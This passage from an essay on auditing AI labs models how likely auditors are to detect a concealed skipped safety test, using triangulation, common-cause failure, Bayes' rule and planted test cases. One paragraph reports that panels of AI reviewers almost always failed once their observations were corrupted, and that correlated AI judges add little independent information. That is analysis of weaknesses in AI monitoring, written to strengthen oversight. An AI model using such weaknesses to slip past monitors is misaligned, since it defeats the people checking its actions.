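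Repeat audits seem the most valuable addition, because they give an auditor a reason to be accurate whoever is paying. Suppose a second team re-examines a random 20 per cent of the releases the first team covered. If the first team hid a finding about one release, the second team would have a 20 per cent chance of examining that release. If the first team hid findings about three releases, the chance of examining at least one of them would be 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). The second team might still miss the problem, and the lab would have to preserve the records so that both teams saw the same evidence. Honest teams may also disagree about an ambiguous commitment, so penalties should depend on facts, such as a missing test, rather than on differences of judgement.

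Rotating auditors is a weaker remedy. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and most violations still went unreported. The supply-chain study found only a 4 per cent difference for returning auditors, though Jin and Lee's study of restaurant inspections found a larger one. Replacing one or two members of a six-person team each year would bring in a new perspective without losing everything the team had learned about the lab.

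Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB in US accounting. Government would approve its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that labs can't shop around for favourable ones, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. Gujarat's regulator could punish false reports but rarely knew which reports were false. An overseer of AI auditors would have the same problem unless it commissioned repeat audits.

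Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry organisation to test advanced models before release. The talks followed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates itself. Such a body could run the fund and assign the auditors. But if the labs controlled its budget and appointments, it could face the same pressure as an auditor paid directly by one lab.

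Some critics would still object to auditors that are independent of the labs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Critics with that concern might expect false alarms rather than unreported problems. Repeat audits would help here too, since a second team with different backers could check whether a reported deviation was real.

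### Secrecy, cost and competence

Anthropic's answer to the need for secrecy is to show evaluators the material it can't publish and have them report evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. They suggest letting only a few auditors read the most sensitive material, on site, and giving the unredacted report to boards and sometimes regulators.

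That reply justifies withholding technical details, but not hiding a finding. An auditor can usually report that a lab released a model before finishing a required test, and leave out how the test works. The lab should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but not to negotiate over the findings.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million audit would cost a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. Staff time could add a lot to that, especially if auditors need help from the few engineers preparing a release. A smaller developer could reasonably ask for a narrower audit.

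Auditors may not be competent to do the work. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, raises similar questions about the state of the science. Brundage and colleagues recommend that organisations form consortia or subcontract work when no single organisation has all the necessary skills. A compliance review also requires less new science than judging whether a model is safe. An experienced investigator can tell from job records and release logs that a test ran two days late, and can call in a specialist to judge whether the test was any good.

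## What is the chance that an audit catches a hidden deviation?

An auditor who reads records, interviews staff and contacts outside suppliers has several chances to find a hidden deviation. The overall chance of finding it depends largely on whether one act of concealment can defeat all of these checks.

### Comparing inside and outside evidence

Triangulation means testing one claim against several independent sources. *The 21st century public company audit* (Bell, Peecher and Solomon, 2005), a book on the accounting firm KPMG's methods, proposes that auditors weigh three kinds of evidence together: what managers say and put in the accounts, what other people inside the company report, and what outsiders such as customers, banks and independent analysts know.

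For the release on 12 March, the manager's slide comes from management, the engineer's account from elsewhere inside the lab, and the cloud company's invoice from outside. Managers can influence both inside sources, so the invoice is most valuable when neither of them shows a problem. An auditor would see the same at an honest lab and at one whose managers had prepared the evidence well.

In experiments, auditors have not clearly used outside evidence this way. Trotman and Wright tested 102 US auditors in *Triangulation of audit evidence in fraud risk assessments* (2012). The outside evidence significantly changed the auditors' estimates of fraud risk only when the two inside sources conflicted, according to the summary in *Vpliv triangulacije revizijskih dokazov na revizorjevo oceno tveganja prevare v Sloveniji* (Ličen and Ličen, 2019).

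Ličen and Ličen ran a similar experiment with 47 auditors in Slovenia. Each auditor reviewed the papers of an invented company whose managers had recorded sales too early, then divided 100 points among seven possible explanations for the high revenue. The researchers varied whether the income statement, the evidence from the research department and an independent customer survey supported the managers' story. The table gives the average probability that auditors assigned to the true explanation.

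| Two inside sources | Outside survey reassuring | Outside survey suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Both reassuring | 18% | 23% |
| In conflict | 20% | 40% |
| Both suspicious | 33% | 63% |

When both inside sources looked clean, a suspicious survey raised the estimate by five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the two groups being compared had six auditors each, and the true increase could plausibly be as large as about 27 points. The study is weak evidence that auditors ignore outside evidence when they most need it, though its result is in the same direction as the American study's.

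An auditor can guard against this habit by asking for the outside evidence even when the lab's own sources agree. She can also write down beforehand what the cloud company's records should contain if the test ran on time. She would then find it harder to explain away a job missing from those records after reading a convincing account from the lab.

### When several sources fail together

If several sources are independent, and each has its own chance p of revealing a deviation, then

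chance that at least one reveals it = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

Suppose an auditor has a 40 per cent chance of finding a deviation in the records, a 30 per cent chance in interviews and a 50 per cent chance by examining live systems. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three methods will miss it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 per cent, so the auditor has a 79 per cent chance of finding it.

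This calculation is valid only if a failure in one source makes failure in the others no more likely. Concealment often breaks that condition. A manager who invents a test result may also tell the engineers what to say and restrict what the auditor sees on the live system. If s is the chance that one act of concealment blinds every source at once, then

combined chance = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)].

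With s at 50 per cent, the combined chance falls from 79 to about 40 per cent. Adding a fourth inside source with a 50 per cent chance of success raises it only to 45 per cent, and no number of inside sources could raise it above 50. An outside source that the concealment cannot reach would raise it slightly more than the fourth inside source does, even with only a 10 per cent chance of revealing the deviation. With a 30 per cent chance, the outside source would raise the combined chance to 58 per cent.

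Reliability engineers call this problem common-cause failure and have long studied it in backup systems. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of nuclear plant controls, explains that such a failure needs a cause and a coupling factor, which lets the cause affect several components. At a lab, the cause might be a decision to hide a skipped test. The coupling factor might be an administrator who can edit both the test logs and the chat archive, or a manager who oversees everyone the auditor interviews. An auditor can look for such people before choosing sources, and prefer pairs of sources that no single person controls.

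AI reviewers can share a weakness without anybody intending it. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes an experiment in which panels of three AI reviewers decided by majority vote. When the researchers introduced a fault in what the reviewers observed, the panels' failure rate on unsafe tasks rose from 0.4 to 99.6 per cent. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

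This matters for audits that rely on AI to read transcripts. The investigators who visited OpenAI in August relied on the same model as some of the agents in the attack. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend adding a check that uses no AI model, such as a simple program that anyone can rerun. A program could match every release to a test result, and a person could reread a sample of the transcripts that the AI had cleared.

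Some outside sources can provide evidence without the lab's cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own work. A private auditor doesn't have that source, but former employees, customers and companies harmed by a model may come forward. The auditor still has to check that an outsider is independent. Wirecard's auditor, for example, had letters from two companies with the same man behind both.

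### An estimate for one skipped test

Suppose a lab releases a model without running a required biology test, and someone invents a result to hide this. An outside team then audits the lab for four months. It reads unredacted documents, chooses whom to interview, and tries to trace every major release, rather than a sample, to its test results. What is the chance that the team finds the skipped test by the end of the audit?

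If nobody had hidden the omission, the tracing alone would almost certainly reveal it. If someone did hide it, the chance of catching it depends on the five inputs below. "Measured elsewhere" means researchers have measured something similar in another field. "Judged" means the figure is an opinion informed by the evidence on that type of source. "Assumed" means there is almost nothing to base the figure on. Ranges are in brackets.

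| Input | One team hides it | Management hides it | Whole leadership hides it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment defeats both records and interviews | 10% (0–30) | 60% (30–90) | 90% (70–100) | Assumed |
| Otherwise, records reveal it | 50% (30–80) | 50% (30–80) | 50% (30–80) | Measured elsewhere |
| Otherwise, interviews reveal it | 30% (10–50) | 30% (10–50) | 30% (10–50) | Judged |
| A tip reveals it | 14% (5–30) | 14% (5–30) | 14% (5–30) | Measured elsewhere |
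| An outside record reveals it | 20% (5–50) | 20% (5–50) | 10% (0–30) | Judged |

The figure for records comes from Feinstein's estimate that US tax examiners detected about half of the unreported income on the returns they audited. The range is wide because looking for an invented test result is different from looking for unreported income. The figure for tips, 14 per cent, is the product of two numbers from fraud research. Tips expose 43 per cent of known workplace frauds, and about a third of serious corporate frauds come to light. The 14 per cent may well be too high, because the two numbers describe different kinds of fraud and the second covers about two years rather than four months.

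Interviews have only an estimated 30 per cent chance of revealing the skipped test, because few people may know about it and those who do have reasons to stay silent. An outside record helps if the lab rented its computing and the auditor can tell from the supplier's data that the job is missing. The chance of detection is lower if the whole leadership is hiding the deviation, possibly with an outsider's help.

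If management hid the skipped test, the chance of detecting it is 49 per cent. The concealment leaves the records and interviews useful in only 40 per cent of cases, and in those cases they have a combined 65 per cent chance of revealing the skipped test (1 − 0.5 × 0.7). They therefore reveal it in 26 per cent of all cases and fail in 74 per cent. There is a 69 per cent chance that neither a tip nor an outside record reveals it (0.86 × 0.8). The records, interviews, tips and outside records all fail in 51 per cent of cases (0.74 × 0.69).

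| Who hides the skipped test | Central estimate | Every input at its least favourable | Every input at its most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 71% | 33% | 97% |
| Management | 49% | 13% | 87% |
| Whole leadership | 28% | 5% | 64% |

The extreme values are unlikely, since every input would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the evidence doesn't rule out a figure well away from the centre. The next table varies one input at a time across its full range and holds the rest at their central values.

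| Input that changes | One team | Management | Whole leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment defeats records and interviews | 63–76% | 36–63% | 23–38% |
| Records | 63–84% | 45–55% | 27–29% |
| Interviews | 65–78% | 46–52% | 27–28% |
| Tip | 68–77% | 44–59% | 20–41% |
| Outside record | 66–82% | 40–68% | 20–44% |

When one team is hiding the test, the result depends most on how well the auditor examines the records. When management is involved, outside records matter most, followed closely by how far the concealment reaches. When the whole leadership is involved, better work with the lab's own records and staff makes almost no difference, and nearly all of the auditor's chance comes from outside records and tips. A lab and its auditor could therefore spend heavily on more interviews and barely improve the odds in the cases that worry outsiders most.

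The ranking partly reflects how wide each range is. The range for the outside record is wide because nobody has tested this at a lab, and an experiment could narrow it. It will be harder to measure how far concealment reaches. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that even in engineering, analysts generally have plenty of information about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together.

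The model is also simpler than a real audit. It assumes that concealment either defeats both inside sources completely or doesn't affect them, and it leaves out how one source can lead to another. For example, a tip that names the release would make the auditor examine its records much more closely. She might also find the test only after the release has reached customers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors inside labs be alerted to upcoming releases and approval decisions, which would give them a chance to ask for the test result before then.

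### What a clean report or a finding means

A reader of an audit report does not know whether a deviation exists or who might be hiding one. Suppose one team is responsible for 60 per cent of hidden skipped tests, management for 30 per cent and the whole leadership for 10 per cent. Weighting the three central estimates by those shares gives an average detection probability of 60 per cent.

To interpret the report, the reader also needs a false-alarm rate and a prior, the probability they gave to a deviation before the audit. If we assume a prior of 30 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, 300 out of 1,000 such audits would concern a release with a hidden deviation. The auditors would find 180 of these and miss 120. They would wrongly flag 70 of the 700 compliant releases and clear the other 630.

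There would then be 750 clean reports, 120 of them wrong, so the chance of a deviation after a clean report is 16 per cent. There would be 250 adverse findings, of which 180 were right, so a finding raises the chance to 72 per cent. This is Bayes' rule, which for an adverse finding has the form

chance of a deviation after a finding = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f],

where p is the prior, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate. The table applies the same audit to readers who start from different priors.

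| Prior | After a clean report | After a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 40% |
| 30% | 16% | 72% |
| 50% | 31% | 86% |

Two reasonable people can therefore read the same clean report and still disagree about the lab, because they started with different priors. The known cases are not enough to establish which prior is right. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, warns that organisations underestimate covert activity because they treat a lack of evidence for it as proof that it isn't happening.

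Reducing false alarms mainly makes findings more credible. If the auditor confirmed every suspected deviation with a second source, and this cut f from 10 to 2 per cent without causing more missed deviations, a finding would raise the chance of a deviation to 93 per cent instead of 72. The chance of a deviation after a clean report would hardly change, falling from 16 to 15 per cent. Clean reports become more reassuring when the auditor detects more deviations. Raising d to 80 per cent, with f still at 10 per cent, would lower the chance of a deviation after a clean report to 9 per cent.

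A clean report also changes what kind of deviation a reader should worry about. In this example, management or the whole leadership is responsible for 40 per cent of all hidden deviations but 57 per cent of those the audit misses, because the auditor finds the work of a single team more easily. A reader who suspects only the whole leadership learns the least, since a clean report lowers a prior of 30 per cent only to about 26 per cent.

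### Testing auditors against known answers

The most direct way to replace these guesses is to plant deviations and count how many the auditors find. A regulator or a lab's oversight board could have a few staff add invented releases to the records, some with a missing test and a forged result. The auditors would know about the exercise but not which releases were invented. Afterwards, the organisers would reveal the planted cases so nobody mistook them for real ones.

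A small exercise gives only a rough estimate of the detection probability. If auditors found 6 of 10 planted deviations, the true probability could plausibly be between 31 and 83 per cent. Finding 24 of 40 would narrow the range to 45 to 74 per cent. The organisers should also plant odd but innocent cases, such as a test with a confusing name or a result stored in the wrong place, to measure false alarms. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report the detection and false-alarm rates together or not at all, since an auditor could detect every deviation by flagging everything.

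Planted cases are probably easier to find than real ones, because the staff who hide them have less time and less at stake. Brundage and colleagues include a tougher test in their highest assurance level, in which a hostile team attacks the verification tools. A lab's executives could also play a dishonest leadership and try to hide a known deviation from the auditors. That would give at least some evidence about the reach of concealment, which is the input with the least support.

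Comparing repeat audits is another way to estimate the chance of detection. Suppose two teams separately examine the same releases, and one finds 12 deviations, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests it detects about 60 per cent of deviations. The second found 6 of the first team's 12, which suggests about 50 per cent. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20 deviations, of which the teams found 16 between them. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many animals live in an area from two rounds of trapping.

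The method underestimates the total when both teams are unable to find the same deviations. If managers had hidden another 20 deviations so well that neither team could find them, the teams' lists would not change and the estimate would still be 20. The teams should therefore use different sources, software and contacts where they can. If both start from a job list supplied by the same manager, both are likely to miss any job the manager left off.

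Repeating an audit every year has the same limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a deficiency in any control she inspects. Her chance of catching a given deficiency is 32 per cent in one audit and 69 per cent over three annual audits, if the deficiency persists and the audits are independent. But the 32 per cent could be an average of 64 per cent for half the deficiencies and zero for the other half, which somebody has hidden from every audit. Three audits would then catch only 48 per cent of all the deficiencies.

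Auditors can also learn from deviations that surface later, through a lawsuit, an incident or a former employee. Each time, somebody should check whether an earlier audit covered that release and what the auditors concluded. Feinstein's study of nuclear plants made a similar comparison. If auditors gave each clean report a probability that it had missed a deviation, outsiders could eventually check whether about 16 in 100 of the reports marked "16 per cent" had missed one.

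Comparing clean audit reports with what later comes to light will take years. A dozen audits a year would produce about nine clean reports, of which only one or two would be wrong. Some of those errors would never surface, and the ones that did would tend to involve less careful concealment, so this comparison would make auditors look better than they are. Planted tests are the best place to start because they are faster and can also measure false alarms.

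### The objection of false precision

Many auditors would distrust this arithmetic. Financial auditing uses a similar calculation, the audit risk model, which multiplies the chance that a serious error arises, the chance that the company's own controls miss it and the chance that the auditor also misses it. AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* objects that every input is subjective, so the model applies mathematics to opinions, and that changing one estimate can halve or double the answer.

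The objection is stronger for AI labs, where auditors have far less experience to draw on. The estimated chance of detecting concealment by management ranges from 13 to 87 per cent, so a company that advertised "49 per cent detection" would be misleading its readers. People who repeat such a number tend to drop the range and forget that most of the inputs were guesses. A lab could also choose the assumptions that made its own audit look best.

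But an auditor who avoids numbers still makes the same judgements. If she writes that three sources agree and the lab therefore probably complied, she has assumed how likely they are to all be wrong at once without stating it. If she writes out the calculation, a critic who disputes the 60 per cent figure for shared concealment can substitute 80 and see how much the result changes.

Some conclusions also hold across most of the range. Suppose the auditor in the management case can add one more source, either an inside source with a 50 per cent chance of success or an outside record with a 20 per cent chance. The outside record adds more whenever the chance of shared concealment is above about 34 per cent, so she can choose it without knowing whether the true figure is 50 or 80 per cent. AccountingTools criticises the audit risk model but still considers it useful for planning, and planning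 seems the right use for these estimates too.

Arms control offers a model for publishing such a figure. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban aims to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90 per cent of the time, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). This target gives a probability for a specific event, and monitors can test their instruments against earthquakes and known explosions. Auditors of AI labs have nothing comparable yet, but they could also state how likely they are to detect specific events. They might report that their audit would probably have found a test skipped by one team, would have had roughly even odds of finding it if management was hiding it, and offers little assurance against concealment by the whole leadership.
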